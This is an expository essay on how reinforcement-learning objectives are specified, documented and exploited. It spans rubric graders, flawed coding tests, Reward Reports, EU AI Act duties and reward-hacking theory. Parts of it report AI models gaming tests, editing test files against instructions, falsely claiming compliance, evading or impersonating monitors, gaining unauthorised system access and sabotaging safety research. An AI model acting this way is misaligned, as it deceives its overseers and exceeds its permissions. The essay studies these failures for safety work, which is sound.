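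The graders' mistakes also followed a pattern. About 36% came from compound criteria, where the grader gave credit even though the answer met only some of the requirements, as in the bicarbonate example. In another 35%, the grader credited something the answer only implied or left out. In the rest, the grader matched too loosely, such as by accepting a related idea. The proportions were almost the same for both graders, so splitting compound criteria should help with either.

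*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for the problem. Every 20 training steps, the researchers score new answers with both the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family, and track the gap between the two scores. This resembles Knox's advice to plot the true and shaped returns separately, except that the stronger grader's score is only a proxy for the true return.

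### Gains on some criteria, losses on others

Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about 1 point for completeness but lost 2.9 for conciseness and 0.9 for factual correctness.

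The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Answers nearly tripled in length during training, and longer answers meet more criteria of the first kind. Mahmoud and colleagues found only a correlation, so they haven't proved that the imbalance caused the decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result in medical consultations, where training on a summed rubric raised coverage by 5 points and cut appropriateness by 28.

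The judges in both comparisons were language models, which may share blind spots. Goel and colleagues got a more encouraging result with human judges. They trained a model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader, and had 25 experts compare plans for 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time, but only 36% of the time when judging feasibility. They rated 84% of the rubric criteria as necessary for a good plan.

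This training may have gone better because Goel and colleagues penalised plans longer than 750 words and used the model from step 100. They chose that step because, from about step 120, the gains no longer appeared in a stronger grader's scores.

Recording a separate score for each criterion would make such trade-offs visible. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that scores on some parts of a rubric fall steadily while the total rises. To fix this, they compare answers on each part separately, so that a part with many criteria doesn't dominate the reward.

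Another option is to give no partial credit. A study by He and colleagues compared two rewards for training models to follow complex instructions. The strict reward was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise, while the fractional reward was the share of criteria met. Models trained with the strict reward gave fully correct answers on 58.1% of test prompts, against 53.6% with the fractional one. The reported score for a mixture of the two was 55.7%, but the three published category scores average 52.8%. The test gave no partial credit, which favours the strict reward, and the fractional reward did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation.

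Their early models also learned to claim in their answers that they had followed every instruction, which misled the grader. He and colleagues fixed this by adding criteria against such claims and against answers that break off early. However, someone had to notice the behaviour first, which is the weakness of all trial-and-error reward design.

### What faulty tests do

A program applies automatic tests the same way every time, but people still have to write tests that accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, shows how difficult this is. For each problem, a model must fix a fault in real software and pass hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

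OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set). The audit didn't cover the other 362 problems, which probably contain fewer flaws of this kind because the model usually passed them.

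Most of the flawed tests were too narrow or too wide. Narrow tests accept only one way of writing the solution. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so many correct solutions failed. Wide tests check for things the model wasn't asked to do. Another problem described one fault, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.

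OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem descriptions. Models were more likely to pass problems they had seen in training, it found, so a narrow test measures memory as well as skill.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and engineers flagged 249. For 9.4% of the tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass.

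These audits examined tests used to evaluate models, but tests with the same flaws would do more harm as rewards. Suppose a narrow test rejects 15 of 16 answers and accepts the one that happened to use the expected function name. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of 3.9, which strongly pushes the model towards guessing or recalling names. If the test rejects all 16, the model learns nothing from the problem. A test that checks too little is even worse, because it rewards incomplete work every time.

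In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model which had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became misaligned in other situations and tried to sabotage AI safety research. Auditing training tests therefore matters for safety as well as code quality.

### How much the wording matters

Rubrics and instructions are written in ordinary language, so they are open to interpretation. Minh Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra plays chess against a strong program. The instructions stated that the test would measure "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the same computer.

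| Wording | Runs in which the model used the engine |
|---|---|
| "your ability" | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with a file defining it as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning", with no file | 1 of 10 |
| A file containing only "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Minh Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count the engine as part of its ability, and that failing to guess an unstated rule differs from knowingly breaking one. We can't tell from the first wording which of these happened, although the model never disclosed in its final output that it had used the engine. With the definition in place, the model lost every game, so it followed the wording even though only a win would score.

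The samples are small, so zero uses in five runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 45%, but chance can't plausibly explain the contrast with 20 out of 20. The last two wordings in the table were among the best of 41 that Minh Hoang tried.

The experiment also compared wordings of a prompt without using either as a reward to train the model, so the result doesn't show that a clearer rubric would produce a better-behaved model. But a grader also receives its criteria as instructions, and may be just as sensitive to an undefined phrase. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that finding the right wording after seeing the wrong behaviour doesn't help much, because people need to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant.

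### Public statements of intended behaviour

OpenAI's published Model Spec, most recently updated in October 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anyone can test whether a model responds as the document describes. But the document isn't the objective, since it doesn't assign a number to an answer and nobody can use it to calculate a return.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes several ways to turn general principles into reward. In one, a model uses a fixed list of principles to criticise or compare answers, and developers train on the resulting judgements. In another, a program writes a separate rubric for each prompt. Every step adds choices that the principles leave open, including the exact criteria, their weights and the grader. These choices affect how well the reward works. Gunjal and colleagues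 found that a short list of general criteria, applied to every prompt, worked worse than rubrics written for each one.

Some researchers publish enough for outsiders to examine those choices. Gunjal and colleagues and Goel and colleagues released their rubrics, so a reader can score invented answers and check whether a dangerous one scores highest. Users of commercial models usually can't do this. They can see when a model's answer contradicts the public document, but they can't tell whether the reward favoured that answer or training failed to remove it.

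## Documenting the objective

The checks described so far require a complete written description of the objective. The table lists what that description contains and what readers can't work out when an item is missing.

| Item | What its absence hides |
|---|---|
| Reward terms, with units and weights | How much delay or money counts as much as a crash |
| Problem discount | Whether the designers want later outcomes to count for less |
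| Algorithm discount | How far training departs from the stated objective |
| Step length | How many seconds ahead a discount reaches, and what a per-step reward adds up to in a minute |
| Start states | Whether a high average score comes from easy trips |
| Termination rules | Whether a crash, a time limit or a parked car ends the run, and what the agent loses or escapes when it does |
| Shaping, clipping and rescaling | Which numbers say what people want and which only help the agent learn |
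| Alternatives rejected, with reasons | Whether the designers tuned the reward to one algorithm, and which faults a later team might bring back |
| Tests passed and failed | How much risk the objective accepts, and which faults the designers already know about |

Omitting even a small detail, such as the length of a time step, can change how readers interpret a reward function. Under Isele and colleagues' driving reward, waiting 1,000 steps carries the same penalty as a collision. At 0.2 seconds per step, that is 3 minutes 20 seconds, but a reader who had to guess the step length and assumed one second would calculate nearly 17 minutes.

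Knox and colleagues studied ten driving papers closely, and only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination rules and step length. For the other nine, they had to get details from the papers' authors. Their standard was less demanding than the table, which also includes start states, rejected alternatives and test results.

Knox and colleagues suspect that incomplete descriptions correlate with flawed rewards, but they haven't tested this. They also think that writing out the details may help designers notice problems. CIRL gave the only thorough description, and its reward ranks a drive that ends in a crash far above staying parked. Documentation doesn't guarantee a good objective, but it lets a reader find the fault with a little arithmetic.

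### Reward Reports

The Reward Report is the most developed template for such a document. The white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) introduced it as a companion to datasheets, which describe data sets, and model cards, which describe trained models. A Reward Report describes what the system optimises.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) sets out a six-part report and includes completed examples for several systems. In one hypothetical deployment, Caltrans, California's transport department, uses RL to smooth stop-and-go traffic at a motorway exit near Oakland. A central program advises self-driving cars on how to accelerate and brake, which steadies the flow of traffic behind them. The reward, however, comes from real research.

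| Part | What the designers write down | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when this reward applies, whom to contact | Researchers built it and Caltrans runs it |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures inside the reward, other measures to watch, known exploits | Smooth the traffic, and also watch throughput and congestion |
| Institutional interface | Whose interests the system affects, how it explains itself, how people can contest it | Oakland and Berkeley can contest its performance every six weeks |
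| Implementation | How they engineered and scaled the reward, how they measure its terms, which algorithm, data and tricks they use | A formula with three terms, whose parameters the stakeholders agreed |
| Evaluation | How they tested the system, and whether the tests predict real behaviour | Simulation, with traffic before deployment as the standard to beat |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, which events force an update, a log of changes | Every six weeks, and after any collision or near miss |

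In the second part, designers separate the measures in the reward from "oversight metrics", which they watch but don't reward, and explain why they left each oversight metric out of the reward. An agent has no direct incentive to game an unrewarded measure, so these metrics can reveal problems that don't show up in the return.

The third part covers recourse, meaning what someone can do about a decision they object to. In the traffic example, only the two cities have a formal right to contest the system. Members of the public can comment if the cities invite them, and Caltrans decides whether to include the comments in the next report.

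### What a reader can find in the traffic report

The traffic report prints the reward formula on its first page, so outsiders can check it. For each step of 0.2 seconds, the reward is

r = 25 − |25 − traffic speed| − 0.1 × (total shortfall in following gaps)

Speeds are in metres per second. The shortfall is how far each advised car's gap to the vehicle ahead falls below one second, summed over those cars. Ten advised cars that each follow half a second too closely reduce the reward by 0.5 points per step, the same as traffic moving 0.5 m/s (1.8 km/h) too slowly. A city engineer may well think this gives safe gaps too little weight.

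The formula has no term for collisions. A collision ends the simulated run, so the agent loses the reward it would have earned afterwards, up to 25 points per step. That loss is large early in a run with flowing traffic, but a crash loses nothing if it happens on the last step or in a jam that would have lasted until the end, because stationary traffic earns at most 0 points per step. Yet the report's plain-language summary of the reward, which the cities receive, lists "continuous avoidance of vehicle collisions" as one of the three terms. Officials who read only the summary would probably assume that every crash carries a penalty.

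The report also describes a run as both one hour long and 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds, but those steps last only six minutes, and an hour would take 18,000. With the stated discount factor of 0.999, a reward at the end of the run keeps 17% of its weight if the run has 1,800 steps and practically none if it has 18,000.

That discount factor appears among the settings of the learning algorithm, so readers can't tell whether it is also meant to define the score. The template makes this confusion easy because it includes a question about the planning horizon but no separate questions about either discount factor, the step length, the start states or the termination rules. Designers who adopt the template should add these questions.

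### Why the document has to change

A description of a system's objective that is complete at release can become misleading later, because developers retrain the system on new data, and people and other machines adjust to it. *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a smart thermostat. When it changes the temperature in a house, the occupants may dress differently and other appliances may use more electricity. These changes affect the temperature that the thermostat measures, but its reward function does not penalize them.

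Gilbert and colleagues call the log of changes the main difference between a Reward Report and other documentation. Each entry records what the designers changed and why, so that they can later compare what they expected with what happened.

In the traffic example, the report reaches version 0.6. The first version covers a system that has run only in simulation. The second records its deployment and the agreement to meet every six weeks. The system then earns less reward on the real road than the simulation predicted. The engineers find that the simulated road was too short for realistic jams to form, so they lengthen it from 500 to 800 metres.

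The engineers then notice that the system slows diesel vehicles. The reward has no term for diesel vehicles, and the original oversight metrics cover all traffic together, so they add a separate measure of diesel throughput. By version 0.6, residents of a neighbouring city have complained about the new traffic flows, and a task force is considering whether to retrain the controller or restrict diesel vehicles on residential streets. The problem is unsolved, but anyone who takes over the system will know about it.

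Gilbert and colleagues invented these events, which illustrate how a log would work but aren't evidence that it does. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) recommends thinking about other deployed AI systems in the same way, even if their developers didn't use RL, because they also take in data from their surroundings and pursue a goal that designers set.

### How the template fared on a real system

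Gilbert and colleagues also wrote a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from its users. Although they used public documents and corresponded with its designers, they left the entries on measurement and engineering tricks blank. For the reward, they wrote only that it is based on minimising safety risk and described a safety detector, so the entry is not enough to calculate a return from.

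The report is more useful for documenting what was undecided. Meta had not made public how often it would retrain the model or what would trigger a review. Users who objected to an answer could do little more than vote it down. They reacted positively to only about 4% of the larger model's messages and flagged even fewer as off topic or nonsensical, so the feedback may reflect only the best and worst answers. As of January 2023, the log listed no updates to the chatbot.

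There is little sign that others have adopted the template. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* teaches it, but Lambert, one of the template's creators, worked at Hugging Face. The project's website, Reward Reports, includes a template, a guide for contributors, and open questions about which applications the framework suits. No company or agency seems to publicly keep a Reward Report for a system it runs, though some may do so privately.

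### What European law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to keep a technical file. The European Commission's text of *Annex IV* lists the file's contents, several of which resemble parts of a Reward Report. Providers must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the relevance of its parameters, and the key design choices with their rationale and assumptions. They must also explain why their performance metrics are appropriate, record relevant changes over the system's lifetime, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that providers must keep the file up to date throughout that lifetime.

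Annex IV doesn't explicitly require a reward function, weights, discount factors, step length or termination rules. The provider of an insulin controller might write that it optimises for healthy glucose levels, without explaining how it weighs a brief but dangerous low against a long period of mildly high readings. A strict authority could read "parameters" as including the weights, but the wording is ambiguous.

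These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed them:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as screening job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

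The amendments leave Annex IV unchanged, but smaller companies may provide the information it requires on a simplified form. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

One reason for the delay is that the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when the timeline was last updated.

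Cars largely fall outside these rules because the Act leaves them, and a group of other products, mostly to their own sectors' laws. Lawmakers are supposed to add corresponding requirements to those laws later. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into this group.

### A specimen entry

A useful description of an objective can be short. The sample below describes the objective from the three-drives example, with a crash penalty that matches a tolerance of about one crash in 100,000 drives. The other details are invented.

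| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Whose ranking | The city's transport board, after hearings with passengers, cyclists and residents |
| Reward | 10 points for arriving without a collision, −1,000,000 for a collision, 0 for everything else |
| Discounts | Problem: 1. Algorithm: 0.9999, so a reward's weight falls to a tenth after 38 minutes |
| Step length | 0.1 seconds |
| Start states | Parked at the kerb, with trips drawn at random from a year of taxi requests, including rush hour |
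| Termination | Arrival, a collision, or 30 minutes after the request. The time limit is part of the task, and the agent can see how much time is left |
| Shaping | Potential-based, with a potential of 10 × the fraction of the route covered, set to 0 at every ending. Reported scores exclude it |
| Rejected | One point per metre and −600 for a collision, because a crash near the end of a 1 km route ranked above staying parked |
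| Tests passed | Success (10) ranks above parked (0), which ranks above a crash (−1,000,000). A policy that crashes once in 50,000 drives scores about −10, below parked. One that crashes once in 200,000 scores about 5, above parked |
| Tests failed | A car that stops halfway until time runs out scores 0, the same as a parked car |
| Known limits | A scraped bumper counts the same as a death |
| Next review | In three months, or after any collision |
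| Log | Version 2: the board changed the crash return from −50, which accepted a crash on up to one drive in six |

A cyclists' group could use this documentation without knowing how the agent learns. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 makes 20 drives a day, one crash per 100,000 drives means a crash every five days on average. At that crash rate, running the fleet and leaving it parked score the same under the objective, and at any lower rate running it scores higher. The group can argue about that figure, or about treating every collision alike.

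### Cost, secrecy and unread paperwork

Critics already consider the AI Act's demands excessive. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains of overregulation and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real". Even according to the amending regulation, compliance has been more burdensome than expected because of late standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

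The objection is much weaker for the core of the specimen than for a full technical file. A training program can't run without a reward function, a discount factor and a rule for ending episodes, so these values already exist in the code and a script could copy them into a document. Consulting stakeholders, running tests and keeping a log for years takes far more work. A small research project could reasonably publish only the values and a few returns, while the operator of a taxi fleet should do the rest as well.

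Companies may also want to keep their weights secret, since competitors could copy them. The Act partly allows this because providers don't have to publish the technical file, which is for authorities and the bodies that assess compliance. But this also prevents passengers and cyclists from examining the objective. As a compromise, the company could publish the returns of a standard set of trajectories and the crash risk the objective allows, and a regulator could confirm them against the full formula. The public could then dispute the trade-offs without seeing the code.

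A harder problem is that people may fill in a form that nobody checks. The traffic report has a wrong step count and a misleading summary of its reward, although its creators wrote it as an example for others. Software could catch errors like the wrong step count by comparing the document with the training program. Correcting a misleading summary requires a reader who works through the formula and has the power to demand a change. Gilbert and colleagues suggest giving a named group of stakeholders the right to trigger an audit, but a company can complete every section of their template without granting that right.

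Neither Gilbert and colleagues nor Knox and colleagues tested whether documentation leads to better objectives or better behaviour. Researchers could test this by repeating the Hungry Thirsty study, having half the participants fill in a document like the specimen above before they train an agent, and comparing how many of each group's final reward functions favour the wrong policy. Until someone does this, the stronger argument for documentation is that outsiders can't check anything without it. Knox and colleagues got their missing details because the researchers behind nine papers answered their questions, but a cyclist who writes to a car company can't count on an answer.

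## How an objective that passes the checks can still lead to misaligned behaviour

Suppose a reward function scores every trajectory correctly except one kind, which it overrates by 10 points. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 ordinary runs, the average error is only 0.001 points, and a random sample of 500 runs has about a 5% chance of including an example. But if the extra 10 points make that kind of trajectory the highest-scoring one, an agent that optimises the reward well will learn to produce it every time, and the average error will rise to 10 points.

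### How far an error can grow

*Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a limit on this growth. Let σ be the standard deviation of the reward function's errors over a reference set of behaviour, such as the runs that designers tested. Let C be the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far a policy's behaviour has moved from that reference. For any two policies with a divergence of at most C,

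difference in average error ≤ 2σ√C

In the example, σ is 0.1. An agent that always produces the faulty trajectory has a C of 9,999, so the limit is about 20 points, and the actual error is 10. If the designer keeps C below 25, the limit falls to 1 point, and the agent can produce the faulty trajectory on at most about 5% of runs. Developers of language models do something similar when they penalise a model for drifting from its starting point. The restriction also applies to rare, excellent trajectories, so it limits how much the agent can improve.

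Common errors can matter too. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models a learned reward as a mixture of what people really accept and a spurious feature that happened to go with it in the data. In this invented case, the spurious feature is flattery and has a weight of 30%:

| Answer | Chance that people accept it | Flattery | Learned reward | Share before training |
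|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and plain | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.66 | 45% |
| Partly correct and flattering | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 45% |
| Wrong and curt | 0.2 | 0 | 0.14 | 10% |

Before training, the reward correlates with acceptance at 0.64, so it looks like a useful guide. But maximising it makes every answer flattering, and the acceptance rate falls from about 70% to 60%.

### When stronger agents did worse

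Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test of whether stronger agents make such errors worse. They wrote nine faulty proxies for the true rewards in four simulated environments and trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
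|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (Atari game) | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
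| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

An agent controls cars joining a motorway from a slip road, and its proxy reward is average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge.

To see why stopping scores well, suppose 19 cars on the motorway drive at 30 metres per second but slow to 28 if another car merges at 25. The average speed of all 20 cars is 27.9 if that car merges and 28.5 if it stays stopped. But the average time to travel a kilometre is 36 seconds if the car merges at once and over 48 if it first waits five minutes. Higher average speed usually means shorter trips, and a designer who had only watched small networks would have had no reason to doubt average speed as a proxy.

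Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy. The correlation was positive in most cases where the agents exploited the proxy, and it was still high after training. Very high correlations went with good behaviour and negative ones with the worst exploitation, but a moderately high correlation gives little protection against exploitation.

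The nine proxies were built to be faulty, so we can't infer from five failures out of nine how often ordinary reward functions fail. Whether the insulin case is a failure also depends on whose objective counts as true. The larger networks gave patients more insulin and lowered their health risk, which Pan and colleagues count as a failure for a patient who cares about cost. They price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 extra units. Many patients would pay more than that to avoid a visit. A "No" in the table covers only network size. Longer training under the Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement, for example, first raised the true reward and then lowered it.

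Abrupt changes are hard to predict from earlier trends. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. Each detector in their main results scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

Later evidence comes mostly from language models. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, report that exploits have become more varied and sophisticated as models have become more capable. Factors other than capability also matter. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that models working on programming tasks sometimes wrote solutions that fitted only the tests, or edited the test file against instructions. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the conflict in 97% of these episodes and discussed whether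 anyone would notice in 35%. Adding one sentence that stated the norm stopped the cheating in every model tested.

### The formal definition of reward hacking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a proxy is guaranteed to be safe. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

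A proxy reward is *unhackable* if there is no pair of policies π and π′ for which switching from π to π′ increases the proxy return but lowers the true return.

The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. A proxy that gives a point for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot follows a fixed plan, because any plan that scores higher than another on this proxy is at least as good for the owner.

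The guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on 50% of days. The first policy has the higher proxy score (0.6 versus 0.5) but the lower true score (0.6 versus 1.5).

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Across all policies, including random ones, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return, which makes it useless, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. To see why, each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each state. Expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by these frequencies, so policies with equal proxy return lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with equal true return. If the two sets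 of surfaces are tilted relative to each other, a small step in some direction raises one return and lowers the other. Random policies fill the space around a point, so there is a policy at the end of that step.

Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because they also fill a region of the space. A finite list of policies leaves gaps. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any such list with at least two policies that behave differently, there is a useful proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward but never reverses its ranking of policies on the list. By the main theorem, that proxy must fail somewhere off the list. A reward function can therefore pass any finite set of comparisons and still be hackable, which is a stronger form of the warning that a TAC covers only the trajectories in its sample.

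The definition doesn't measure the size of the failure, though. If the true penalty for a crash is 1,000,000 points and the written one is 1,000,001, the two are hackable, but the loss would be negligible. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. The definition also counts policies that an agent would almost never come across in training, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee that covers only a reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward function. This guarantee is closer to what a designer needs to know before deploying an agent.

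Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning, will always be hackable with respect to everything the agent's owner values, because it is a proxy for those values. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment. This is compatible with the advice to write better objectives if designers test both the objective and the trained agent, since an objective with smaller errors still leaves the agent less to exploit.

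### Learning a different goal from the right rewards

Even a perfect reward function determines only how behaviour is scored during training. Suppose the gridworld correctly gives −1 per step, but the goal is in the top right corner in every training episode. One agent could learn to go to the goal and another to go to the top right corner, and both would take the same steps and earn the same returns. No check of the reward function could distinguish them. If someone then moves the goal, the second agent will still navigate competently, but to the top right corner. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*.

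Varying the goal's position in training would fix this case, because the two goals would then earn different returns. But this requires the designer to guess which features the agent might confuse. It also can't distinguish two goals that coincide wherever anyone computes a reward, such as doing the task well and doing whatever the grader will score highly.

Some researchers call models that have learned the latter goal *reward seekers*. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) argues that a trained system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming, although developers only used them to adjust the network. Bengio uses words like "seek" as shorthand for this pattern, without implying anything about consciousness. On this view, more capable systems are better at finding actions that serve the learned goal. Staying in operation and gaining control would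 help with almost any goal, so training could favour both without anyone rewarding them.

The evidence on reward seeking is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses invented documents to teach a model which behaviour its grader favours and which behaviour another authority, such as the user or the law, favours. The tester then checks which of the two the model follows, and whether that changes during RL. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model trained on tasks with checkable answers, and did not reproduce the original result. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't refute that result, but it suggests that RL on checkable tasks needn't produce reward seekers.

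Cheating on programming tests can't settle the matter either, because we would expect it both from a model that has learned to get graders' approval and from one that has learned to make tests pass whether or not that earns reward.

### Tampering with the reward signal

A reward function is written in terms of the world, but the agent learns from a number that a program computes from sensors, logs and files. *Reward tampering* means corrupting that program or its inputs. Suppose a taxi's objective subtracts 1,000,000 points for a collision, and the program detects collisions with an accelerometer. A car that disables the accelerometer can collide without losing the points. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical agent that finds a memory bug in the code of its reward function and exploits it to get an extremely high reward.

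Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, with the corrupted signal as the proxy. A reward function could in principle penalise all tampering if the state includes its effects, but in practice the designer needs a second sensor to detect tampering with the first, and the agent may be able to tamper with that one too.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates exploits of a flawed reward from exploits of a loose environment, because they need different repairs. Designers fix a flawed reward by changing what they reward, and a loose environment by removing bugs or enforcing rules they had left implicit. The boat race is an exploit of a flawed reward, while the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 better fits the second group. In that incident, AI agents pursued success on an evaluation by gaining unauthorised access to outside computer systems, which their operators had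 never sanctioned. A scoring rule can rank all the ordinary solutions correctly and still fail to account for a route like this.

### Can anyone safely test a long-term planner?

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 about "long-term planning agents" (LTPAs), advanced systems built to maximise reward over a long horizon. Knox quotes their argument that "both safety and validity cannot be ensured when testing sufficiently capable LTPAs".

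If a test gives the agent a real opportunity to tamper with its reward or remove people who stand in its way, a dangerous agent may take it. A capable agent may recognise when a test offers no such opportunity and behave well until it has one, so good behaviour in that test is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

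Knox's reply relies on another passage, which says that if such agents are ever permitted, rigorous technical and regulatory work would have to come first. Knox presents better specification as part of that work.

Knox's reply is fair but limited. Adding up the returns of a crash and a parked car requires no agent, so there is none to behave well just for the test. But without an agent, the method can examine only the objective, and only on trajectories that people think of. The dilemma also concerns what the agent learned and whether it can reach its own reward signal. Better specification seems necessary for such agents but far from sufficient, and Knox's reply is compatible with the case for restricting them in the meantime.

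### Rewards with an imperfect monitor

A version of this problem can arise even when agents have no long-term plans. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses a set-up that resembles the training of current AI agents. The agent receives a positive reward for completing its task and a negative reward when a monitor detects that it broke a safety rule, but the monitor misses some violations.

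In a simple case, breaking the rule pays if

increase in chance of success × reward for success > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose success is worth 10 points, the penalty for being caught breaking a rule is 100, and breaking the rule raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. Breaking the rule gains 4 points on average before penalties, so it increases expected reward whenever the monitor catches fewer than 4% of violations. A monitor that catches 10% is enough at the start of training. But more training can make the agent less safe if it learns to hide its violations so that the monitor catches only 3%, because breaking the rule then increases expected reward.

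Baum concludes that reward optimisation can favour treating safety rules as obstacles instead of as evidence of what people want. It can also favour motivated reasoning. If an agent reasons that a rule doesn't apply and its resulting actions get more reward, training reinforces that reasoning, even though nobody scores it. Separate alignment training may not help, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart can learn to follow the rules in only one of them. This would undermine tests for the same reason Cohen and colleagues give.

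An incentive analysis identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, which an algorithm doesn't always find. A model that never tries a violation in training doesn't learn that violations are rewarded, and in the programming experiments one clear sentence was enough to stop the cheating. But Hu and colleagues cite cases in which models trained against monitors learned exploits too subtle for the monitor to catch, or impersonated the monitor.

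Designers can find part of the fault by comparing the stated rule with the reward in the program. Under the stated rule, all violations lose 100 points, but the program subtracts 100 only for *detected* violations. If designers run the preference-order check on the program's version, they will see that an undetected violation that succeeds scores 10, while a failure without a violation scores 0. However, the check can't tell them the probability of detection, which changes as the agent learns.

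Raising the penalty to 1,000 points should lower the break-even detection rate to 0.4%. *TAP* (2026) explains why this may fail under GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of attempts. If one drive in a group of 16 ends in a crash and the others score the same, the crash has an advantage of −3.9 whether its penalty is 50 points or 1,000,000. In groups without a crash, the penalty has no effect, so training still favours skipping safety checks to save effort. In the *TAP* experiments, agents trained with a larger penalty still rarely checked before acting. A carefully chosen crash penalty can therefore pass every test of risk and still barely influence the trained agent.

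*TAP* proposes comparing policies by their worst outcomes instead of their averages. An algorithm that preserved the relative size of penalties would also address this fault, and *TAP* acknowledges that with raw rewards, a larger penalty could shift the choice towards checking.

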